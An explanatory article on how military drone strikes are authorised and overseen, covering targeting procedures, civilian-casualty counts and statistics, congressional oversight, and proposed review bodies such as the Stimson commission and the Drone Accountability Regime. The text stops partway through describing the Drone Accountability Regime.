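# Oversight of military drone use as a whole, and its part in keeping lethal decisions with people

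## Who decides on a drone strike, and who checks the decision

Institutions outside the military chain of command oversee military drone use by examining how armed drones are used and reporting on it. Legislative committees, commissions and inspectors do some of this now, and scholars have proposed an international watchdog, the Drone Accountability Regime, to do more. Most of these bodies look at operations over months or years. Commanders and crews decide on each strike, through a procedure that often begins days before the crew fires a weapon and that overseers usually see only afterwards.

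An armed drone is a weapon-carrying aircraft with no crew on board. Usually a pilot and a sensor operator control it over a satellite link from a ground station, often on another continent. British forces adopted the term "remotely piloted" in 2011 to stress that people take part in every critical decision of a mission. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine manual now archived, the Royal Air Force's Reaper had by then flown more than 70,000 hours over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It was the only armed British drone, and more than 80% of its missions were for surveillance and reconnaissance. The same crew might therefore watch a place for hours and then fire on it.

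### How a strike is authorised

Ordinary drone strikes go through the same procedure as strikes by crewed aircraft. British Reapers flew under the same political authority, chain of command, law and rules of engagement (the directives on when and how forces may fire) as other aircraft. A US Defense Department lawyer similarly wrote in a letter that the military generally treats a weapon from a drone like one from any other aircraft. Manes (2010) submitted the letter as evidence in a lawsuit, in *Manes Declaration Exhibits*.

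David Whetham, a scholar of military ethics, described the procedure used in Afghanistan in *Killer Drones* (2013) and again in *Targeted Killing* (2015), where he drew in part on a fire control officer's account on BBC radio. Staff establish that the force may attack the target and estimate the harm to civilians, and a commander approves the strike. The crew must refuse if the order is unlawful, and a recording preserves what happened. Published doctrine gives the details.

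How long these steps take depends on when the target is found. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know of well in advance, and normally looks 72 to 96 hours ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets found during the day's flying. It follows essentially the same steps, but staff may have only minutes to complete them.

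Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, a validation board first decides which candidates go on the target list. The force commander normally chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. A separate no-strike list names people and places that law or policy protects, and some sensitive targets need review by national governments or NATO's strategic command. Being on the target list does not authorize an attack, because NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement. Someone must also positively identify the target, meaning they are reasonably certain that what they see is a valid military objective.

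Staff then estimate how many civilians the strike might kill or injure and what else it might destroy. Armed forces call this collateral damage estimation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026) summarises an independent consultant's findings on British practice. Analysts watch the site and study its "pattern of life" (who comes and goes, and when). They adapt American estimation methods, add national restrictions and lean towards caution, and in riskier cases specialists model the worst outcome.

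American forces once set a limit on estimated civilian casualties, called the non-combatant cut-off value, above which a commander needed approval from higher up. The Pentagon removed it from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in Defense Daily that with such a figure, officers at least had to discuss what loss of civilian life they would accept in a given theatre. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method.

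Whoever holds target engagement authority, the power to approve an attack, decides on a strike. A senior commander can delegate this power, depending on the kind of target, the weapon and the expected harm to civilians. A planned American mission is approved in advance, and the air commander then gives the authority to the crew, who must follow the mission's instructions. For a target that appears in flight, the U.S. Air Force wants the command post with the best information about the situation to hold the authority, and the crew may need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft. Whetham also describes this controller, whom American forces call the joint terminal attack controller. In British operations, a legal adviser and a policy adviser must take part in the decision.

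Armed drones can shorten the targeting sequence. American airmen divide dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the "target" step, staff check the no-strike list, the law and the estimate of civilian harm, and obtain approval. This step can take longer than any other. When the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, the crew may find and fix the target almost simultaneously, then engage it without lengthy coordination and approval. The legal requirements stay the same, but fewer people may have time to check that they are met. Troops also remain free under NATO's procedures to defend themselves with necessary and proportionate force, so a strike to save a patrol under fire may bypass much of the planning.

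The crew are the last people who can refuse to carry out a strike. Ney (2020), then general counsel of the Defense Department, reminded American service members that they must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war and must report possible violations. This duty is narrow. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, cites the case of Lieutenant William Calley, who claimed that he had killed Vietnamese civilians on orders. The court held that such an order was "palpably illegal", so any soldier would have known it was unlawful. A soldier who merely thinks an order tactically foolish has no such ground for refusing it. The Orders Project's *Sourcebook* (2025), from a group that connects service members with lawyers, points out that they may be disciplined for disobeying a lawful order and also for obeying one that turns out to be unlawful. Drone crews face a further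 difficulty, because they can see a man on a screen but can seldom check the intelligence that put him on a target list.

Crews more often have reason to hold fire because they doubt the target's identity. Geographical Imaginations' *The Grim Reaper* recounts how a Reaper crew in Afghanistan refused a shot that ground troops had requested because the crew had concluded that the man in view was not a Taliban fighter. The troops were hard to reassure. In another case, a British crew watched a sniper team shoot at friendly forces through a hole in a wall, but the rules of engagement still required positive identification.

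Finally, records make it possible to review a strike later, but the force that carried out the strike holds them. Sensors on the aircraft store the data they collect, and British forces keep strike data for extended periods. NATO also wants a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties as part of the assessment after an attack.

### Drone strikes and targeted killings

A drone strike is a means of attack, whereas a targeted killing is a state's decision to kill a particular person. Whetham uses the legal scholar Gary Solis's definition, under which the state directs the intentional killing of a specific individual who takes a direct part in hostilities and whom it cannot reasonably capture. A commando or a sniper can also carry out such a killing. A Reaper crew that fires on a mortar team shelling a patrol has carried out a drone strike but not a targeted killing.

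On 21 August 2015, a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen, near Raqqa in Syria. According to a parliamentary account reprinted in the legal casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the House of Commons had authorised force against Islamic State in Iraq but had expressly not endorsed airstrikes in Syria. The prime minister told Parliament on 7 September that the killing was an act of self-defence against attacks that Khan was plotting. Two days later, a journalist asked the Attorney General's Office for its correspondence on the approval of the strike. The Upper Tribunal dismissed her appeal in *Corderoy & Anor v The Information Commissioner & Ors* (2017).

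Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pressed Sir David Omand, who had chaired a University of Birmingham commission on drones, about killing named people in countries where Parliament has not approved military action. His evidence touched on whether such killings need their own policy. He reported the government's position that a drone is one weapon system among several, subject to the same rules and laws. That position adequately describes an ordinary strike in support of troops, but it does not settle who may order the killings the committee was asking about.

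### Command, legal advice, investigation and oversight

Public debate often confuses four activities involved in a strike. One is command, the authority to order the attack, which carries responsibility for the result. Political leaders head the chain of command and decide how far down it that authority can be delegated. ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) draws on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, who described how President Trump and his aides lowered the authorisation level for lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

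Lawyers inside the force advise the commander on whether an attack would be lawful, and the commander decides. Their influence depends a good deal on whether their superiors want to hear them. In 2025, a month after becoming defense secretary, Pete Hegseth fired the top judge advocates general, the military's senior lawyers, whom he has described as "roadblocks".

When someone alleges harm or reports an incident, the force investigates its own conduct, sometimes candidly. After a crewed American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, for example, military investigators found a series of human and technical errors. But the capacity to investigate is uneven. British policy stresses record-keeping but does not define who investigates civilian harm or by what standard. The consultant who carried out the UK Ministry of Defence baseline study found no central register of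 incidents or allegations. Technical experts compare each allegation with strike records. They dismiss most allegations, and nobody systematically records why.

From 2022, the United States assigned about 200 people to a civilian-harm mission that mapped where civilians were before operations and examined reports of harm afterwards. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the mission had been cut by March 2026. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Hegseth made the cuts against the advice of senior officers and that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration.

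External oversight comes from people who do not answer to the commander, such as members of Congress in the United States. The Defense Department's inspector general is a mixed case because the office sits inside the department but outside the chain of command. *Amid Mounting War Casualties, Pete Hegseth “Defunded and Impeded” Efforts to Protect* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the inspector general found the civilian-protection effort largely "inactive", and that ten members of Congress warned Hegseth in a letter that cutting it might break federal law.

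Overseers usually start from what the military tells them. On 10 August 2026, the Pentagon sent Congress its report on civilian casualties in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026), the report claimed a strong record of compliance with the law of war. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths from all its operations, including those that did not involve drones. CBS News noted in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) that the count excluded everyone who died in airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

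Oversight also differs from accountability. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, whom Whetham cites, treat accountability as one party's right to hold another to a set of standards, judge whether it has met them, and impose a sanction if it has not. Accountability is therefore a form of power. A body that can examine and report but cannot impose sanctions has oversight without full accountability, unless voters, courts or a legislature act on its report. The American civilian-harm mission shows how far oversight can fall short of accountability. Officials cannot formally close its coordinating centre without the consent of Congress, but Wes Bryant, a former adviser there, says that it has no mission, mandate or budget.

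### What an overseer asks

Any standard for judging a strike includes its legality, which depends on three basic questions. The first is whether the state may use force there at all. This depends on the United Nations Charter and on grounds such as self-defence or the consent of the state where the attack takes place, and it was the main point in dispute in the Khan case. The second is whether the person or object is a lawful target. The principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and on civilian objects. The third is whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage the commander anticipates. This test of proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. For example, a bridge that carries both army trucks and school buses may be a lawful target, but attacking it may still be disproportionate.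 Commanders must also take precautions. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, the ministry refers to "constant care" to spare civilians and presents its damage estimates as a way to show due diligence. Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs killing and sets stricter limits.

To judge the resort to force, an overseer needs the government's legal reasoning and its grounds for seeing a threat, and to judge the choice of target, the intelligence behind it. Proportionality depends on what the commander expected at the time. The death toll cannot settle it, because a strike may have been lawful on the information then available even if it killed many people, or reckless even if it killed no civilians. Without the staff's estimate of the expected harm, an outsider can establish the actual harm but can hardly judge the decision.

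The whole procedure also depends on people having enough time to examine a proposed strike, question it and refuse it. Officers and officials who spoke to the British consultant questioned whether they could sustain the present level of scrutiny in a large, fast war, and software already does parts of this work to varying degrees. It is unclear whether review of drone use as a whole can keep machines from taking over the decision to kill. It is also unclear whether such review can prevent a given strike, since Parliament learned of the Raqqa attack seventeen days after it happened and Congress received the Pentagon's count for 2025 the following August.

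## What the whole record shows that a single strike does not

Aggregate use means all the drone operations of a force or state over a period. A record of it covers the number of strikes, where they took place, whom they targeted, what harm they did, and how commanders reached their decisions. An investigator who has only the file on the 2015 Raqqa attack can ask whether that attack was lawful, but would need the files on the other strikes to find out whether British commanders had begun to accept weaker evidence than they did a year earlier.

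### More than a pile of strike reviews

A force can review hundreds of individual strikes without reviewing its drone use as a whole. It usually reviews a strike because somebody has alleged harm, so the reviews leave out strikes that drew no complaint, and without those it can't work out how often strikes go wrong. Reviewers must also record the same facts in the same way so that their findings can be combined.

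American reviews often failed on this second point. At Congress's order, two research organisations, RAND and CNA, independently assessed how the Pentagon handles civilian casualties. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, found that the military typically treated each investigation as an independent event. Investigations varied widely in detail, and people who had taken part in an incident often never saw the results. The military tracked individual reports of harm, but the researchers concluded that this did not mean it was learning from them. McNerney told Army Times (2022) that the data management was a "hot mess", with spreadsheets scattered over various shared drives. Even the defense secretary's office had trouble getting data.

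Mistakes recurred as a result. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten members of one family. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) recounts that the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and did not see children outside the frame of the drone's video. Assessments in Afghanistan had documented both kinds of error a decade earlier.

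With the whole record, an overseer can calculate an error rate, the share of all strikes that were harmful. The overseer can also check whether standards have drifted. Each approval may seem reasonable compared with the one before it, even if the hundredth rests on much thinner evidence than the first. Growing reliance on force is also hard to see in a single case. *'Congress Perhaps?'* (2018), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of drone strikes under President Obama at roughly ten times the number under President George W. Bush. Even if there was a good argument for each strike, an overseer who saw the total could still ask whether using drones had become a habit.

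The record also allows an overseer to compare official casualty counts with outside ones, and to ask the hardest question, which is whether the campaign as a whole makes the state safer (its strategic effect). In *Rethinking the Drone War*, Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) judged that strikes appeared to have weakened enemy networks in places such as Pakistan in the short term. They warned that over a longer period, civilian deaths can radicalise people and lead the host government to restrict operations.

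### An invented example: 200 strikes

In an invented example, a force carries out 200 strikes in a year, and before each one its staff are 97% confident that no civilian will be harmed. If that confidence is justified and the strikes are independent, the expected number of harmful strikes is 200 × 0.03 = 6. The standard deviation, which measures how much the number tends to vary by chance, is √(200 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 2.4. Most years would have between four and eight harmful strikes. About one year in seven would have nine or more, so nine would not be strong evidence that the staff were overconfident.

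Now suppose that 20 strikes cause harm during the year. That is almost six standard deviations above the expected number, and if the staff's 3% estimate had been right, the chance of 20 or more would be about three in a million. The real risk was probably nearer 10% than 3%. Yet each approval may have looked sound. For any one of the 20, the staff could reasonably say that they had allowed for a 3% chance of harm and were unlucky, but bad luck can't plausibly explain all 20.

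The calculation does not show what went wrong, and somebody would have to go back to the files to find out. The analysts may have trusted short video clips too much. Or a single bad informant may have been behind a dozen of the strikes, in which case those strikes were not independent and 2.4 understates the part that chance could play.

The method also needs a fair number of strikes. Two harmful strikes out of 20 is the same 10% rate, but two or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time even if the staff's 97% figure were right. Most of all, somebody has to discover the harm. If the force learned of only a third of the 20 harmful strikes, its records would show about seven, and its confidence would seem justified.

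### Two studies of the campaign in Pakistan

Researchers have tried to measure the harm from the American drone campaign in Pakistan, which has since ended. New America, a think tank that kept a database of the strikes, recorded the last one in July 2018.

*Rethinking the Drone War*, which Marine Corps University Press published, covers 2004 to 2013. Larry Lewis, who wrote the part on casualties, had no official figures, so he used databases from New America and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British media organisation. Both collected press reports, and the Bureau added court documents and its own field investigations. Lewis took the minimum estimates from each. New America listed some of the dead as "unknown", so he calculated its figures twice, once without these people and once counting them as civilians.

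| Pakistan, 2004–13 | Bureau | New America, confirmed civilians only | New America, with unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 383 | 370 | 370 |
| Civilians killed | 416 | 258 | 456 |
| Strikes that killed civilians | 75 | 32 | 75 |
| Share of all strikes | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| Civilians killed in each such strike, on average | 5.5 | 8.1 | 6.1 |

The share of strikes that killed civilians fell over the decade. Before 2008, when there were few strikes, it was 64% in the Bureau's data and 70% in New America's with the unknowns included. It fell to about a third in 2008 and 2009, as the number of strikes rose, and was 13% or 14% from 2010.

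Lewis still saw room for improvement. Civilian casualty rates were significantly higher in Pakistan than in counterterrorism operations in Afghanistan, although he cautioned that the two countries are not necessarily comparable. Data from Afghanistan also indicated that drone strikes were more likely to cause civilian casualties than several other forms of attack, including those by crewed aircraft. American officials had described drones as "surgical", a description nobody could have tested by studying a single strike. Lewis argued that they were confusing the precision of the aircraft with the quality of the whole process, from training and planning to learning from past mistakes.

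A falling rate does not show what caused the fall, and commentators used the same databases to support opposite views of Obama's reforms. In May 2013, Obama announced that outside declared war zones the United States would strike only with "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured, replacing the earlier standard of "reasonable certainty". In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) tried to determine whether the stricter standard had saved lives.

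Raman and colleagues used regression discontinuity. In this method, a researcher fits one trend line to the months before a rule takes effect and another to the months after, then treats a sudden jump between the lines as the effect of the rule. They put the start of the standard at July 2011, almost two years before the speech. Former officials had told them that the government introduced the standard well before announcing it, and a statistical search of the Bureau's data found a break at that point. They estimated that the standard reduced civilian deaths by 12 a month, or about two per strike. They also simulated what would have happened under the old standard and estimated that the new one prevented 320 deaths.

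The raw number of civilian deaths did fall steeply. Using the midpoint of the Bureau's high and low estimates, Raman and colleagues counted 607 civilian deaths in 263 strikes before July 2011 and 90 in 167 strikes afterwards, a drop from about 2.3 deaths per strike to about 0.5.

It is much less certain that the new standard caused the drop. In their most cautious calculation, the monthly estimate is only marginally significant (p = 0.069), and it loses significance when they widen the window to four years on either side (p = 0.144). They found no sudden drop when they analysed strikes individually instead of by month. They also chose the date partly by searching the same data for a break, which made them more likely to find a sudden drop there. In Lewis's figures, the share of strikes that killed civilians had generally been below 20% since 2010, so much of the improvement came before the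 date they chose.

Raman and colleagues concede that by 2011 the United States may already have killed the most dangerous targets and that the remaining ones may have changed their behaviour, but point out that neither the number of strikes nor the number of militants killed jumped at the same time. The study's text gives 351 strikes, but the totals in its summary table add up to 430. The study is good evidence that the strikes became less deadly to civilians, but weaker evidence of what caused the change.

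### Official and outside counts

In June 2011, Obama's adviser John Brennan said there had not been "a single collateral death" from the strikes in the previous ten months. The databases recorded civilian deaths in that period. The government later published its own figures for strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015, which put civilians at about 3% to 4% of the dead. Independent estimates for roughly the same years range from 7% to 15%. Officials replied that they had intelligence outsiders lacked, and that some armed groups spread false reports.

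Lewis and Vavrichek give reasons why official counts run low even when officials report honestly. Fighters in such wars wear no uniforms and live among civilians. Forces that look only from the air can miss bodies under rubble. Misidentification distorts the count most, because soldiers who mistake a civilian for a fighter will also report the dead person as a fighter. In July 2008, American aircraft bombed what their crews believed were militants in the Deh Bala district of Afghanistan. A military spokesman denied that the strike had harmed anyone except combatants. After local people found and identified the bodies, the military accepted that the dead had been walking to a wedding.

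Journalists found a much larger gap in the air war against Islamic State in Iraq, where crewed aircraft flew alongside drones. According to Democracy Now! (2017), the American-led coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 airstrikes, or about one in 157. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal went to places the coalition had bombed and found civilian deaths in one strike out of five. Khan told Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, that the 103 airstrikes in their sample had killed 75 civilians and that the coalition had admitted none of these deaths. The sample is too small to establish the rate for all of Iraq, but the rate it found is about 30 times the official one.

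Khan later sued for the military's own assessments of such reports and obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866. Her New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, analysed these files together, which military officials admitted they had never done. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible. In more than half of these, someone had walked or driven into the target area after the crew fired. These hundred-plus cases suggest that crews needed a wider camera view or a second drone watching the surroundings. Officials often describe such a death as an awful but unavoidable accident, and it looks like one when its file is read alone.

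The official files could also have led an overseer to focus on the wrong problem. They attributed only 4% of cases to misidentification, but at the sites the reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for almost a third of the deaths and injuries. Investigators had visited the strike site in only one of the 1,311 cases, and the forms they filled in had no boxes for the specific causes of an error. Lewis had tried to analyse such files together for a Pentagon study in 2018, but Khan reported that almost all of Lewis's findings had disappeared from the final text.

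### Patrols, alarms and what Congress asked

Congress could have demanded this kind of analysis but seldom did. The executive branch briefed congressional committees partly with "storyboards", short narratives of individual strikes that gave the target, the weapon and the outcome. According to CNAS, members tended to ask why the military had struck at that place or time, why it had used that weapon, and how the loss of the target would affect the terrorist group. They asked less often whether the programme worked as a counterterrorism tool, or whether drones circling over communities for long periods helped terrorists recruit.

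No member, staffer or committee saw all the strikes in all theatres, except possibly the congressional leaders, who had no time to concentrate on one programme. Nobody in Congress could therefore compare how different agencies carried out strikes. The CNAS paper describes the position in 2018, and its account of what members asked is an informed judgement rather than a count of their questions.

Political scientists distinguish two ways a legislature can watch an agency, using terms from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a portion of an agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up ways for citizens and interest groups to complain, and act when somebody does. Congress has used both (Brookings, *Congressional Oversight*, 2016).

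Oversight by alarm takes few resources and directs attention to cases that somebody cares about. Many scholars believe alarms control agencies more efficiently than patrols do. Others object that the people who raise alarms may have an interest in exaggerating, so an agency may waste time answering false accusations.

The larger difficulty with drone strikes is that the people with the most reason to complain can seldom raise the alarm. A family in Pakistan's tribal areas has no representative in Congress, and few journalists could get in to hear its story. Where outsiders had access, they uncovered a great deal. McNerney and colleagues cite a review by the Pentagon's Joint Staff, which found that external reports brought to light 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Khan found that when journalists or aid groups had investigated on the ground first, the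 military's death tolls roughly matched theirs. In the other cases she checked, the real toll was almost double the official one. Oversight that relies on outsiders to raise the alarm therefore produces a record that is fullest where reporters can travel.

In a patrol, overseers would draw strikes at random from the complete list, including those nobody has complained about, and examine each closely. They could use the results to estimate an error rate for all strikes, and could in principle sample decisions involving software in the same way. This requires trained staff and access to secret files. The storyboard briefings resembled a patrol in that they did not wait for a complaint, but the agencies supplied the stories.

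### Where totals mislead

Even a complete record can mislead when it is summarized. In the Bureau's figures for Pakistan, four strikes out of five killed no civilians and the rest killed between five and six on average, so the overall average of 1.1 per strike does not describe a typical strike. October 2006 alone accounts for 81 deaths, about 13% of all the civilian deaths that Raman and colleagues counted before July 2011. They left that month out of one of their plots to make the rest easier to read. That is reasonable in a chart about trends, but an overseer who saw only the chart would not know about the worst month of the campaign.

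Statistics also cannot establish guilt. If a crew deliberately kills a family, the force's low error rate over the year is no defence, and an investigator has to reconstruct who knew what and who gave the order. Random inspection is a poor way to find such a crime, because a patrol that examines 200 strikes out of 10,000 has only a 2% chance of picking any particular one. Strike-level review therefore has to continue alongside aggregate review, and complaints remain valuable however well the patrol works.

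Totals also depend on who counts as a civilian. Under international humanitarian law, a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. When Lewis applied this rule to the 198 unknowns in New America's data, the count of civilian deaths rose by more than three quarters, and the share of strikes that had killed civilians more than doubled. The choice can also reverse a trend. In July 2012, CNN used New America's data to report that the civilian death rate was at or close to zero. With the unknowns included, according to Lewis and Vavrichek, the rate was higher than in either of the two previous years.

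The New York Times had reported a few weeks earlier that the American government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The government later denied treating all such men as combatants. Without the government's working definition of a combatant and the underlying cases, an overseer cannot tell how much of the difference between two totals comes from different labels rather than different evidence.

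Very large numbers of cheap drones would strain all of this further. Present methods are designed for strikes that are distinct events, each with video, a target file and an officer who approved it. McNerney and colleagues found that a high tempo of operations already makes harm difficult to assess, and that commands planning for war against a comparable power were unprepared to deal with civilian harm. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) judged American efforts to reduce civilian harm incomplete or ineffective overall, even in the smaller wars of the past two decades.

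A force that attacks with 1,000 small drones a day would carry out 7,000 attacks in a week, more than twice the 2,866 casualty reports that the American military is known to have assessed for Iraq and Syria over more than three years. No staff could review every attack, but a random sample would still work in principle, because its precision depends mainly on the size of the sample rather than the number of attacks. If inspectors examined 200 of the 7,000 and found that 20 had harmed civilians, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 15%.

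But they could do this only if the force kept a usable record of every attack and somebody could find out what had happened on the ground. A drone that destroys itself on impact may leave no record except what its operator chose to save. The inspectors would also have to define a strike. If ten drones hit one house and kill a family, the force could record one harmful strike or ten, which would change its error rate.

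## Proposed bodies: commission, board and international ombudsperson

A complete record is of little use for oversight unless somebody outside the force has the right to read it. In the early 2010s, when the United States carried out nearly all lethal drone strikes, American officials and scholars proposed several new oversight bodies. In May 2013, President Obama said he had asked his administration to consider ways of extending oversight beyond its reports to Congress. He mentioned a special court and an independent board within the executive branch, but had doubts about both. He thought a court that approved strikes in advance would raise constitutional problems, and a board might add bureaucracy without increasing public trust in the process.

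Three months earlier, Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency, had suggested on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2013) that the president and Congress name prominent, trusted Americans to a commission. Its members would stay outside the chain of command, review drone operations and report to both branches. Hayden was uncomfortable with putting judges between the president and his forces. He thought that the drone programme needed political support to last, and that a trusted commission might provide it.

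Others on the programme were sceptical. Jane Harman, a former congresswoman who favoured a special court, asked what training the commissioners would have and called the record of commissions fairly bleak. Reuel Marc Gerecht, a former CIA officer, pointed out that the intelligence committees of Congress could already review the president's actions if they wanted to. Hayden's commissioners may also be slow to find fault with a programme if their job is to sustain it. He did not explain what they could see or whether their reports would be public.

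### Five design choices

The designers of a review body must decide who appoints it, what it may see, whom it may question, what it may publish, and what follows from its findings. Three other American proposals went further than Hayden's on at least some of these points.

The Stimson Center's *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* (2014) called for an independent commission to review lethal drone policy. John Abizaid, a retired general, and Rosa Brooks, a law professor, chaired the Washington think tank's ten-member task force, which included former military, CIA and State Department officials.

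In *The United States Needs a Drone Board* (Defense One, April 2015), David Medine and Eliza Sweren-Becker proposed a board to examine plans to kill American citizens abroad. Medine then chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with a counterterrorism mandate, and they wanted that agency to do the work.

The following month, *We Need an Independent Review of Drone Strikes* (Lewis, 2015) asked for a single large study instead of a standing body. Larry Lewis also analysed the casualty figures for Pakistan.

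| | Hayden's commission | Stimson commission | Drone board | Lewis's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | President and Congress | President, by executive order | Existing agency, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms | Administration |
| What it examines | Drone operations | Policy, the approval process, and past strikes of its own choosing | Each plan to kill a US citizen | Many incidents together |
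| When | Not specified | After strikes | Before strikes | After strikes |
| What it publishes | Not specified | Unclassified annual report | Annual figures, perhaps edited recommendations | Not specified |
| What follows | Report to both branches | Recommendations | Advice the president may reject | Changes in tactics and policy, if officials accept them |

An executive order is quick because Congress does not have to act, but a later president can revoke it just as quickly. To protect the commissioners from political pressure, the Stimson task force wanted them to have fixed terms and adequate staff and funding. It also wanted people with experience of the armed forces, intelligence, diplomacy, law and human rights. Medine and Sweren-Becker would exclude anyone from the military or the intelligence agencies to raise public confidence. That might well work, but people who have planned strikes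 know what information a file is likely to lack, and a board without them would depend heavily on its staff.

A commission's access to information probably matters more than who sits on it. The Stimson commissioners could inspect government documents at their discretion, interview officials and choose which past strikes to examine, rather than rely on the storyboards that agencies prepared for Congress. They would also cover both the CIA and the military, which often worked together on strikes but reported to different committees. The task force feared that officials might assign a strike to whichever had the more accommodating overseers.

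However, the task force listed only documents and officials, and did not mention survivors or visits to the places that drones had hit. In Iraq and Syria, military investigators who worked from files missed much of what reporters later found on the ground. A commission that read the same files could repeat their mistakes.

The Stimson commission would report at least once a year to the president and to the armed services and intelligence committees, and would publish an unclassified version. The president could review the reports before Congress received them, but only to remove intelligence sources and methods and other matters that executive privilege legitimately protects. Executive privilege is the president's right to keep some internal communications confidential, and its limits are disputed. The task force did not name anyone who could overrule the president for removing too much.

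None of the four bodies could order a change, so by Grant and Keohane's definition they would provide oversight without full accountability. The Stimson commission could recommend new safeguards, as well as compensation or "solatia" (sympathy payments) for the families of civilians.

### One citizen at a time, or many strikes together

Medine and Sweren-Becker based the drone board on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take a life without due process of law. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that an American detained as an enemy combatant must be able to learn the factual basis for the detention and rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. The drone board would give a weaker version of this protection to Americans whom the government planned to kill.

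A department that nominated a citizen as a target would notify the board at once and send it the evidence. In the rare case where the government could warn the target, he could send a lawyer. Otherwise a staff attorney with full access to the file would argue his side but take no part in the board's deliberations. The board would ask whether it was nearly certain that the person was an operational leader of an enemy group and posed an imminent threat. It would then advise the president, who would make the final decision. In an emergency the president could act without waiting for the board.

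Each year the board would publish how many cases it had considered, how often it had advised against a strike, and how often the president had followed its advice.

But the board would review very few cases because it would not consider foreign targets. According to the Stimson Center, by June 2014 the government had acknowledged killing four American citizens in targeted strikes, which had clearly killed several thousand other people. Medine and Sweren-Becker argue that the Constitution does not protect foreigners abroad unless they are in American custody, and that reviewing every target would constrain the president too much as commander in chief.

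The board would not have examined the deaths that prompted the article. In January 2015, American strikes killed an American hostage, an Italian hostage and two American members of al-Qaeda. The government apparently did not intend to kill any of the four, so it would have had no nomination to send to the board.

Lewis wrote about the same hostages, but focused on how the government learns from mistakes. Obama had promised an investigation. Lewis answered that the US military had taken the same approach in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2009. It had investigated each incident, changed its guidance and promised that such a thing would not happen again, but more incidents followed.

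Lewis credits the Joint Civilian Casualty Study with breaking the cycle. General David Petraeus requested this classified outside review, which covered all potential civilian casualty incidents over several years and compared the records of different forces. Because its analysts were independent, they could question what the forces took for granted. Lewis was its lead analyst and wrote it with Sarah Sewall of Harvard, so he is not a neutral judge of its success. Still, his method is well suited to finding recurring errors. Its weakness is that once the review ended, nobody would have a duty to check two years later whether the force had changed.

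### The Drone Accountability Regime

The most elaborate design is international. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, co-author of that definition of accountability, set it out in *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime* (2015) and summarised it in *It's Time for an International Drone Accountability Regime*, published by Just Security. By "regime" they mean, as is common in international relations, a set of rules and institutions through which states deal with a shared problem.

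Buchanan and Keohane think that drone strikes harm fewer civilians than most other forms of force against terrorists, and they do not want to ban drones. But they see three risks. A state can send a drone across a border more easily than it can send soldiers, so it may violate other states' sovereignty more often. Because drone strikes are cheap and put none of its own people in danger, it may be tempted to use force where diplomacy would work, or to kill someone it could have captured. And attacks on civilians are harder to detect, because there may be no soldiers and few aid workers on the spot to report them.

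Buchanan and Keohane doubt that national oversight can deal with these risks, because even well-meaning leaders find it politically damaging to stand up to their security agencies and tend to give more weight to their own citizens than to foreigners. They would have preferred a treaty but thought one politically impossible, so they designed an informal arrangement with four parts.

In the **Assembly of States**, permanent representatives would meet regularly to bargain and to publicise suspected violations. The Assembly would not make binding rules, but it could authorise action against an armed group, such as Islamic State, that had acquired lethal drones. That power might attract governments with little interest in accountability. Buchanan and Keohane leave the Assembly's voting procedure open.

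The **Transnational Council** would consist of non-state organisations. The founders would invite bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, which would help write the Council's rules and invite others. Its members would have wide access to information, and their job would be to make lapses public.

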